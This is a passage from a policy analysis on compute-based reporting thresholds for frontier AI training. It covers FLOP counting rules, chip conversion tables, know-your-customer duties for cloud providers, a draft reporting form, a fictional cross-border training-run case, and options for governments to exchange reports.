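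Such differences can be large. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture of experts, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of this. A joint regime could work with either rule if all parties used the same one.

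The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. Providers report it to two significant figures and explain their method. The margin is sensible for estimates made before training ends, but it leaves doubt about which models cross the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, and one that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ may have stayed just below 10²⁵. A joint regime could remove most of this doubt by requiring a report whenever the upper end of the estimate crosses the threshold. With a 30% margin and a threshold of 10²⁵, providers would have to report any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

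The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify this model would therefore become the provider of the modified version only if it could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, which gives modifiers a good reason to ask for it.

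The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider, which is a third of the original model's training compute. On a plain reading, though, successive modifications could each stay below the threshold while together exceeding it. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last version has used more than twice the original amount, but none of the three has become a provider. A joint regime could avoid this by having each company pass on a running total of compute with the model.

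### Converting chips and number formats

Regulators also need to count machines, and American export rules do this with total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A facility threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s.

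The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach the two training-run thresholds, assuming 40% utilisation and 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip.

| Cluster | TPP | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 386 | 3,860 |
| 10,000 H100s | 158 million | 29 | 293 |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 2.9 | 29 |

A facility threshold of 12 million TPP fits reasonably well with a run threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since the smallest site it covers would need more than a year to complete such a run. Large runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. To finish in four months, a developer would need about 2,400 H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP and about 24,000 for 10²⁶. These estimates of time and chip numbers assume 40% utilisation, and each would double at 20%.

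These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips can also use shorter, less precise numbers, and each halving of the length roughly doubles their speed. TPP corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but the multiplier is 8 instead of 16, so its TPP hardly changes.

FLOP totals contain no such correction. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues support this for common formats, because at the same total FLOP a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. But the choice of format can then determine whether a run is reportable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. If such a cluster ran for four months at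 40% utilisation, it would perform about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.7 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. Only the second figure is above the European threshold. A company that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed in its calculation would declare only half the operations it performed.

Because of the same ambiguity, the revoked American threshold for clusters could mean anything from 25,000 to 100,000 H100s. The lower figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for networks in which half the numbers are zero.

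Chinese chips make an agreed conversion more urgent. Suppose a Chinese chip performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no faster 8-bit mode. A data centre with 10,000 of them holds about 8,100 H100-equivalents if the parties compare 16-bit speeds, but only about 4,000 if they compare 8-bit speeds. China could choose the lower figure when it wants to look weak and the higher one when it wants a larger allowance under some future limit. American officials could do the reverse. TPP would also give about 8,100, which overstates the chips' performance in 8-bit work. It also leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which affect how much of its peak speed a cluster can use.

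The parties could count compute consistently by using a shared table that lists every AI chip model and its peak speed in each number format. The table would exclude special cases, such as the doubled speeds quoted for calculations that skip zeros. Companies would declare model numbers and quantities, and governments would use the table to convert these into computing capacity. If the table contained an error, governments could correct old declarations without asking companies to file again. China's industry ministry already states its national total in 16-bit arithmetic, so this kind of conversion should be familiar to it.

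Very short number formats will need a separate rule. Some experimental networks reduce each parameter to a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier in the model formula could then fall from 6 to 0.16. They derive 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, and a company that counted its operations instead would get a total about 38 times higher. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, whereas the American order also covered integer operations. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader word "operations", which would keep developers within the rules if they switched to integer arithmetic.

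### Choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

When Heim and Koessler compared the two thresholds in 2024, frontier models used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the European threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, while the American one would cover only future models. As of July 2024, they knew of one model with an officially reported total above 10²⁵ (Inflection-2) and a handful of others that outsiders estimated to be above it. No developer had reported a model above 10²⁶.

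If training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year, frontier models now use almost thirty times as much as in mid-2024, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold that was once above every known model would now be somewhat below the leading ones.

Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count of models above either threshold. Epoch AI keeps a public list for 10²⁵, but it rates several entries as low-precision. It estimated the figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵, from the model's test scores. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. The number above 10²⁶ is less certain. Far fewer companies can find the 24,000 H100s needed to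 reach 10²⁶ in four months than the 2,400 needed for 10²⁵, but some have long had enough. xAI had a cluster of 100,000 by July 2024.

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. They think 10²⁵ catches too many models of earlier generations, which probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10²⁶ would also suit a joint regime because the American states already use it. The EU would lose nothing, because it could keep its lower threshold at home and report only runs above 10²⁶ to the joint regime.

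The main argument for a threshold of 10²⁵ is that a threshold of 10²⁶ might cover many American runs but few Chinese ones, which would be hard to defend in Washington. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, and DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have needed almost four years to reach 10²⁶ in 16-bit arithmetic. The imbalance may not last. China has an estimated two million H100-equivalents, over 80 times what a four-month run of 10²⁶ requires, so its largest companies could reach the higher threshold if they concentrated their hardware.

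The right threshold depends largely on how burdensome a report is. In the EU, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings duties to evaluate and secure the model, and a company may fight hard to avoid them. A declaration with a name, a date and a compute figure is much less work, so it could apply at a lower threshold than a fuller report. The parties could ask for such a declaration from 10²⁵ and a fuller one from 10²⁶. If they can agree on only one threshold, 10²⁶ is probably the better choice for now, provided that they also collect figures on hardware.

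Lower thresholds for particular fields are harder to justify. For biological models, the revoked American order set a threshold of 10²³ operations, which 10,000 H100s can reach in seven hours. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense. Data quality can matter much more than compute for specialised biological tools, and a threshold that many laboratories can cross is difficult to administer.

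### Runs, facilities and companies

The thresholds in force apply to training compute because legislators were worried about individual models. A regime could also set a threshold for a facility's computing capacity or for all the compute one company controls.

A threshold for training runs produces the most useful information about models, but it relies on developers to add up the compute themselves. Erben and colleagues warn that what counts as a single run is becoming unclear as developers train in several stages and keep updating models after release. A company could call each stage a separate run, so the rule has to count compute across all of a model's stages, as the Commission's does.

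A facility threshold is simpler because chips have a fixed peak speed, so the owner can work out before any job begins whether it must report. A site with 758 H100s draws about a megawatt, which is above the 500 kilowatts at which European data centres already file energy reports, though it may be too small for outsiders to detect. But owners can avoid reporting by dividing their hardware between sites. Ten sites with 700 H100s each would all fall below 12 million TPP, yet together they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 42 days.

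Adding up all the chips that a company owns or rents would prevent this trick. But a company threshold alone does little to identify important models. Amazon and Google would exceed any sensible threshold every year because of their ordinary cloud and advertising business, so their filings would look much the same whether or not they had trained a new model.

The three reporting units (facility, training run and company) work better together. Companies could report each facility above 12 million TPP and each training run above a FLOP threshold. A company whose smaller sites together exceed the facility threshold would have to list them all. This last rule would mainly deter companies from splitting their hardware across sites to stay below the threshold, so it might never produce many filings.

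### Whether training compute still tracks capability

The case for thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observed link between training compute and capability. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that these thresholds are short-sighted because the link is unstable and developers can improve a model without training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to obtain a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference.

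*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes the strongest claim about inference. It suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or generates many answers and picks the best. Ansari offers this as a possibility, not a measurement, but it is clear enough that more compute at inference can reduce the training compute needed. None of the threshold rules Ansari compares imposes any duty related to inference.

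Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and evaluations would then determine what the developer has to do. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies very large platforms by a simple count of 45 million monthly users and only then requires them to assess their risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view, although it calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Heim and Koessler add that evading the threshold is partly self-defeating, because a developer that cuts its training compute will generally get a weaker model.

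Using thresholds as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint that they catch harmless models, since a later evaluation can release those models. It doesn't help with dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody will evaluate a model that was never reported. How serious the misses are depends on which technique the developer uses.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest to deal with. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the European threshold might miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. The Commission adopted much of that broader interpretation in its guidelines a few months later. A regime that counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would run the risk that the paper described.

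Compute is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, training a large "teacher" model and then a small "student" to imitate it. Suppose the teacher takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the student 8 × 10²⁴. The Commission's rules leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, so a developer that releases only the student may not have to notify the Commission. A joint regime would catch the teacher if its threshold applied to every training run, whether or not the model was released. It would still miss a company that distils a competitor's model by paying for access and collecting the answers.

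Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the gain from using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They did not expect such improvements to advance a model by several generations. Progress in reasoning models has since made that expectation less reliable, and the Erben study, which Heim co-wrote, accepts that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

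A training threshold cannot detect heavy inference, because the developer does no extra training. A facility threshold does cover the hardware, because it counts chips regardless of what they run. It cannot show which model runs on them or how capable that model is, but a government would know which companies have enough hardware for inference on that scale. This is a strong reason to give hardware reports as much weight as reports on training runs.

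Most critics of training thresholds still want to keep them as a filter. Ansari calls them a useful pre-screen that cannot regulate what happens after training. On present evidence, a report that a model's training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP is a good sign that the model deserves attention, but the lack of a report is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Governments therefore need the power to ask about models below the threshold, similar to the Commission's power to designate them.

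### Keeping the threshold up to date

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and lets companies plan, but it soon becomes outdated. At fourfold annual growth, training compute takes about 20 months to rise tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI concludes that any regulation of this kind must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time.

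A regulator with the power to revise a threshold may not use it. The European Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and the figure reflected the technology of 2023.

Alternatively, the threshold could be indexed to the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a similar moving definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released. An index would keep the number of filings fairly steady. But if governments published a threshold of exactly one tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the secret size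 of a competitor's run. A company's run might also move above or below the threshold after it had started, because of what another company had done. Erben and colleagues mention that the threshold could instead follow the general trend among frontier models, which would avoid most of these difficulties.

The facility threshold needs a separate index based on hardware growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the facility threshold rose fourfold each year to keep pace with training runs, it would soon exclude many of the sites it was meant to cover.

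Expert review can consider factors that no index measures. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing twice a year how many models the threshold covers, how capable recent models are and how much algorithms have improved. The evidence may support both lowering and raising the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make a dangerous capability available for less compute. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise it, for instance that models above it have turned out to be harmless, that it now covers smaller companies, or that society has learned to cope with the risks. The parties can resolve this conflict only if they have agreed on what the reports are for. They should let the threshold rise if they want to monitor the most advanced models, and let it fall if they want to track one particular danger.

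Among rivals, each review could turn into a negotiation in which one government blocks any change. To keep a deadlock from freezing the threshold, the agreement could include a default increase. For example, the run threshold might double every year unless the parties' experts agreed on another figure by a fixed date, and each new figure would apply only to runs that began later. Training compute is growing faster than the threshold would, so the regime would gradually cover more models, which makes some allowance for better algorithms. Any government that wanted a different figure would have to persuade the others.

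### Signs of a bad threshold

Companies that want to avoid reporting will tend to stop just short of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and officials found twelve runs between 7 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ but only two between 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁶, they should suspect that developers are shrinking their runs or lowering their compute estimates. For hardware, similar warning signs would be a series of sites with 700 to 750 H100s, or neighbouring halls registered to different owners.

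Officials can detect training runs clustering just below the threshold only if they have data on runs below it. Public estimates are too rough, since a 30% error is enough to put a run on the wrong side of the threshold. Officials could get the data by requiring developers to file a brief notice for runs at or above half the threshold, or from cloud companies' records. Lowering the threshold in response to clustering may only move the cluster. Counting related runs together, or making the report less burdensome, would do more to reduce developers' reasons for staying below the threshold.

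A threshold that is too low produces more filings than officials can read. A regulator prepared to examine 20 models closely could not keep up with the 103 to 306 that may exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If, from one review to the next, officials take longer to ask their first question about a filing and a larger share of filings never leads to a question, the parties should raise the threshold or shorten the form. If officials instead keep learning about important models from the press, and the developers can truthfully say they had nothing to report, the threshold is too high or applied to the wrong unit.

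## Deciding who files, what they declare and when

The information a government might ask for about a large training run can be split among several companies. The developer knows about the run, the compute provider knows about the hardware and the customer, and the building's owner knows about the site and its power supply. These may be three companies in three countries, or one company, such as Google, may fill all three roles.

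### What each filer can and cannot see

Only the developer can add up the compute used in a whole training run, because it knows which chips it used for which model, at which stage of training and at which provider. It may know little about rented hardware beyond what the contract says, which could identify the cloud region but not the building or its owner. The developer also has the most to lose from reporting, since its filing can draw a regulator's attention to its model.

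Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and held six interviews with them. Providers know who pays, what hardware each customer has and for how many hours. The hours are hard for customers to falsify because providers measure them for billing. Many providers also record power draw and the traffic between machines. By design, they normally cannot see a customer's code, data or model, so a provider can report that a customer had 10,000 H100s for 60 days, but not whether the customer trained one model or five. Ansari adds that a provider's records leave out hardware the customer owns or rents from other providers.

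Providers can guess what a customer is running from how it uses their chips and network. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips evenly busy, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, software has distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers ran most of the workloads in such studies themselves, under fairly uniform conditions, and a customer might disguise its work. Even a 5% error rate would misclassify ten of every 200 customers. It seems safer to have providers report what they measure and developers declare what the work was.

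It makes more sense to require the facility report from whoever owns the chips, and to use the building owner's energy records as a check. The building owner knows the address, grid connection and electricity use, and can report them whether the chips are used for training or inference. But if tenants install their own machines, the building owner may not know which chips are inside, and electricity use alone doesn't show whether they are AI chips. The building owner also has no contract with the tenants' customers and usually can't name the developer.

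Reports from a developer and its provider serve as a check on each other because the developer works from its training logs and the provider from its invoices. If the developer leaves out a rented cluster, the provider's report reveals it, and if the provider leaves out a customer, the developer's report reveals that. If each failed to report one run in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one run in a hundred would go unreported by both.

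This advantage disappears if the two coordinate. Heim and colleagues warn that developer and provider have unusually strong incentives to collude when they are the same firm or close partners, citing OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon as examples of close ties. They also insist that a company should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal. A company that trains on its own chips would have to file both reports, but one would no longer be an independent check on the other. The authority would need an outside source, such as the company that sold the chips.

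### The know-your-customer proposal

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for American compute providers.

Under this scheme, the provider counts each customer's chip-hours and converts them into operations. The threshold is roughly the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold give the provider time to check the customer. If a customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, the provider cuts off access.

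The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number. It also identifies key staff and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. It records these people's full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers. It checks the information against government registers and asks in general terms what the compute is for. It also investigates anyone subletting the compute.

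The provider then watches for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project, or a pattern that looks like training when the customer had declared inference. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include being on a sanctions list, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models needed. The provider also keeps records of the large jobs it accepts and refuses.

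Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use far less or far more compute than the threshold. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

The scheme would need changes before a joint regime could use it. Egan and Heim designed it to find risky customers, so a French developer that passed every check might never appear in a report to the government. A cross-check works only if the provider reports every customer above the threshold. The common rules, at least, would also have to omit the risk profile. It includes strong links to a "country of concern", and Beijing would be unlikely to sign an agreement that treated links to China as a warning sign.

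### Compute providers as intermediaries

A year later, Heim and colleagues gave the provider four roles. It would secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers claim and enforce the rules by restricting access. In many cases the provider would hand over its records only when the law required, although regulators might demand automatic reports of very large training runs.

To verify declarations, the provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model efficiently. It then studies how different jobs behave on each configuration and uses the results to set technical limits or train a classifier. When a customer requests one of these configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity and takes a declaration of the planned work. It compares the actual work with the declaration, asks questions if they don't match, and can refer unresolved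 cases to the regulator. It could also hold back the chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the total compute the customer uses. If a customer splits a run among several providers, the size of each cluster can still show that it was working at the pace of a reportable run. They also argue that splitting a run is difficult because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the compute used for existing models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This argument works well for runs far above the threshold, but a developer could split a run only slightly above it between two providers.

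This proposal suits a joint regime better than the original scheme because it compares the provider's data with the developer's declaration, so the provider need not judge whether the customer or its model is dangerous. The comparison would be new for American providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026.

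### Privacy, cost and competition law

Critics of customer checks object first to the loss of privacy. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, considers checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, whereas laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. They also distinguish it from the American proposal of January 2024, which would have required providers to verify every foreign customer, however small.

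The reply works for chip-hours, which contain no personal data, but not for the birth dates and home addresses that Egan and Heim would have providers collect. A joint regime could avoid much of this problem by leaving identity papers with the provider and sending governments only the names of companies. Some legal risk would remain. Heim and colleagues expect American collection of data on European customers to face the kind of court challenge that struck down two earlier EU–US data agreements. To address this, they suggest that American providers report on customers based in allied countries to those countries' governments.

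Cost is the other main objection. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They reply that compute checks would affect only a few customers and a few rich providers, one of which, Microsoft, had called for such checks. In 2023, a threshold at GPT-4's level caught only a handful of models. It will catch many more in the coming years, but the work of checking will grow more slowly than the number of models, because a developer that trains ten models needs only one identity check.

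Competition law is a further obstacle. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to spot customers who split a job among them, but American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They propose official guidance and cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two providers have in common. Reporting to a national authority would be simpler, because the authority could add up the figures without Amazon learning what Google's customers rent.

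### A common form

*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) proposed a G7-backed Global Compute Registry. Owners of large clusters would report their location and capacity, any change of possession, and everyone they gave access to. They would also have to state the type of use, including foreseen applications and risks.

The form below is illustrative, and no government has adopted it. It has fewer items about use than the registry's list but would require more exact quantities. Developers would fill it in for a training run, providers for a customer and chip owners for a facility, and each would leave blank what it cannot know.

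| Field | What the filer enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and ultimate owner | Registered name and number of the filer, the company that controls it, and the customer or provider at the other end of the contract | The authority can add up filings from subsidiaries and match the two sides of a rental |
| Place | Country and site | Two filings about one cluster can be recognised, and governments know which sites are on their territory |
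| Chip type and number | Model number, quantity and chip-hours used | One shared table converts all chips, and the hours of developer and provider should agree |
| Total FLOP | Estimate, method and margin of error | The threshold depends on this figure, and the margin tells officials how far to trust it |
| Dates | Start and end of the run or rental | Officials can check whether the chips could have done the work in that time |
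| Purpose class | Training, inference for customers, internal inference or other | Officials can tell new models from everyday services |
| Run identifier | A number that the authority issues for each run | Filings about the same run can be joined |

Providers should report chip-hours and leave the FLOP field blank, because they may not know how efficiently the customer used the chips. Those hours may include experiments as well as the declared training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it, so a provider could accurately report 30 million chip-hours for a customer whose declared run used 10 million. The developer should report both its total hours at each provider and the hours used for the run, so that the authority does not mistake experiments for concealment.

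The purpose classes are broad because precise ones would be hard to check and risky to disclose. Egan and Heim concede that providers can collect statements about planned use but can't easily verify them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that when a company moves compute towards models that work on its own research, the change can show how quickly it is automating that research. But a detailed breakdown could reveal the company's strategy to competitors, so they suggest that developers publish summaries and give sensitive figures to regulators in private. A separate class for internal inference would show a large shift of compute to internal use without revealing what the models were working on.

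The form leaves out code, training data, model architecture and parameter counts, because they are among a developer's most valuable secrets and the authority can ask to see the calculation if a FLOP figure looks wrong. It omits safety test results because they describe the model, and European and Californian rules already cover model risk separately. Chip serial numbers would stay in the owner's inventory until an inspector needed them. The form also omits the foreseen applications and risks included in the registry proposal, since a developer may not know them when training starts and could write almost anything. How much of the remaining information foreign governments should see is a separate decision.

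A standard form also lets software do the first check. For American export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes machine-readable customer reports on an online platform. The platform would compare them with licences and shipping records, then flag missing reports, duplicates and reports filed for the wrong facility. Officials would review all high-risk submissions. An authority receiving compute declarations could check them in much the same way.

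### When reports fall due

Belfield proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier training run. Only advance notice gives officials time to ask questions before the model exists. However, the figures are forecasts, and some runs will change or never happen. Charnock and colleagues point out that the news is also valuable to competitors, who could learn of a new run long before the release. The notice can therefore be very short, listing only the company, the planned FLOP, the sites and the start date.

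A report filed when compute use crosses the threshold contains a measured figure, but the largest clusters pass 10²⁵ FLOP within days, so it gives officials little more time than a notice before the run would. This trigger is more useful for providers, who may not know in advance how much compute a customer will rent. Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold serve this purpose.

Quarterly reports suit hardware and inference, which have no clear beginning or end. At the current rate of capacity growth, a three-month-old count is about a fifth too low, which is tolerable. Quarterly reports alone are too slow for training runs, because a run that starts in early January can finish before the quarter ends. The American proposal of 2024 therefore asked for companies' plans as well. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the government's follow-up questions, according to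 Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development* (2024).

A sale of hardware should trigger its own report. Otherwise, if 5,000 chips are sold the day after a quarterly filing, the authority's records will show the wrong owner for three months. Behrens and colleagues want owners to report changes of possession, especially when part of a cluster goes to a country outside the regime, because the seller's report may be the last information any member government receives about those chips. A takeover should also trigger a report, because it changes the ultimate owner even if the chips stay where they are.

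A workable calendar would combine these triggers. Developers could send the short notice before a run and the full form within 30 days after it ends. Providers and chip owners could file quarterly, and buyers and sellers could report a transfer within 14 days. These deadlines are illustrative. Companies that have filed once should keep filing for some time even when they have nothing to report, as the American proposal required. The authority can then tell a company with no activity from one that has missed its deadline.

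### A worked case: one run in two countries

In this fictional case, a French developer trains a model from 5 January to 5 March 2027 on 20,000 H100s of its own in France and 10,000 in Malaysia that it rents from an American provider. Both clusters run for the full 60 days at 40% utilisation. The French chips perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations and the Malaysian ones about 2.1 × 10²⁵, for a total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

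Under the rules in force in December 2026, the developer would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to put the model on the European market. The provider would have no general duty to report the customer's compute, though the American chip rule of November 2026 might require it to check its customers. Under a joint regime, the filings would depend on the threshold.

| Filing | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP |
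|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on the run | Due, 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not due |
| Provider's report on its customer | Due, 14.4 million chip-hours (about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Not due |
| Developer's report on its French site | Due, 20,000 H100s | Due, 20,000 H100s |
| Provider's report on its Malaysian site | Due, 10,000 H100s | Due, 10,000 H100s |

Facility reports are due in both columns because each site is far above the threshold of 12 million TPP. With a training-run threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, governments would know that the 30,000 chips existed but not that they had trained a model together. A brief notice for runs above half that threshold would fill this gap, since the run exceeds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

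The Malaysian site appears in the table only because the duty follows the American company abroad, as it would have under the 2024 proposal. Stinebower's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* describes that proposal as covering the foreign branches of American companies. A branch is legally part of the company, but a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is a separate company and might fall outside that wording. A joint regime should therefore explicitly cover subsidiaries.

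The choice of trigger greatly affects when the authority learns of the run. Advance notice would reach it before 5 January. The run as a whole would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on 14 January, but the provider's share would not pass it until 3 February, halfway through the rental. With only quarterly reports of past activity, the authority would not learn of the run until after 31 March, when training had been over for almost four weeks.

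With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Malaysian compute appears in both the developer's total and the provider's report. An official who added the two would get 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than the run used. If the provider assumed that its chips always ran at peak speed, it would report 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the sum would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold that the run never reached. The rented chips could also be counted twice, if the developer listed all 30,000 chips as its own capacity and the provider also listed its 10,000.

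A shared run identifier keeps the authority from counting a run twice when both the developer and the compute provider report it. When the developer sends its advance notice, the authority issues a random number for the run. The developer gives the number to the provider, which does not release the chips without it, and both companies put it on their reports. The authority takes the run's total FLOP only from the developer and uses the provider's chip-hours as a check. It takes its count of chips only from their owners' facility reports.

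In this case the developer and the provider should both report 14.4 million chip-hours in Malaysia. If the provider reported 21.6 million, the authority would ask what the other 7.2 million were for. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments.

The provider does learn from the number that the rented chips are part of a reportable run. This matters when the provider is also a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic. Authorities could issue numbers to any large customer that asked for one, so that having a number would reveal little.

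A developer could also request two numbers and report one run as two. The authority would have to add up reports by ultimate owner as well as by run to detect this. A developer that never sent a notice would have no number, so a provider that followed the rules would refuse to release the chips. If many provider reports arrive without a number, either providers are ignoring the rule or developers are starting runs without notice. If developers declare rented chips but no provider files a matching report, the most likely explanation is that the provider is outside the regime or has failed to file.

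## Exchanging reports between governments

The fictional French developer reports its 14.4 million rented chip-hours to a European authority, and its provider reports the same hours to an American one. Malaysia, where the chips are, receives neither report. Nobody can check that the two reports match until one authority sends its report to the other or both send theirs to a third body.

### Four routes for the reports

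Governments could publish the reports in a common register. They would not need to agree on who may see what, but companies and governments would disclose little because anyone could read it. National totals are the most realistic entries. China's industry ministry already publishes one, and the United States could publish its own without anyone else's consent.

Governments could also exchange summaries in pairs, using a common template. Each government would choose its partners and how much to tell each one, so Britain might send customer-level detail to the United States but only totals to China. As an example of what national safety institutes might want to share, Belfield describes a company telling one of them that it will begin training on 1 September. The drawback is that any two governments could fail to agree to an exchange. If the United States and China did not exchange summaries,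 most of the value would be lost, because those two countries hold most of the compute.

A small joint secretariat could hold each party's totals, such as its H100-equivalents and its numbers of large facilities and runs above the threshold. Its staff would check that everyone had used the same conversion table and send the combined figures to all parties on the same day. The secretariat could not identify runs split between countries from totals alone. It would also need each run's identifier and chip-hours, but not the companies' names. In the French case, it should receive the same figure of 14.4 million chip-hours from both authorities under one identifier, and it would alert them if their figures differed.

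The most ambitious route is an international agency that collects reports itself, questions companies and eventually inspects data centres. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

The judgements in this table are illustrative.

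| Route | Speed | Trust needed | What the US would concede | What China would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Immediate once a government publishes | None in the recipients, because everyone sees the data | Locations and sizes of its developers' clusters, which attackers could use | A public account of its hardware, including chips that American rules barred it from buying |
| Bilateral exchange | Weeks after each filing | High, but only in chosen partners | Data on American companies in Chinese hands, or else no direct link | The same in reverse, plus a common form it did not write alone |
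| Joint secretariat | One to three months | Moderate, in a small staff | A national total on agreed definitions | A national total that includes private clusters |
| International agency | Years to build, then fast | Very high | Foreign officials questioning its companies | Foreign officials in its data centres |

A joint regime probably needs both bilateral exchange and a secretariat. Allies could match named filings directly, while the secretariat would let the United States and China exchange totals even if they refused a direct link. An agency would be better at finding undeclared compute, but the United States and China would have to agree at the outset to the terms they are least likely to accept.

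### The published designs

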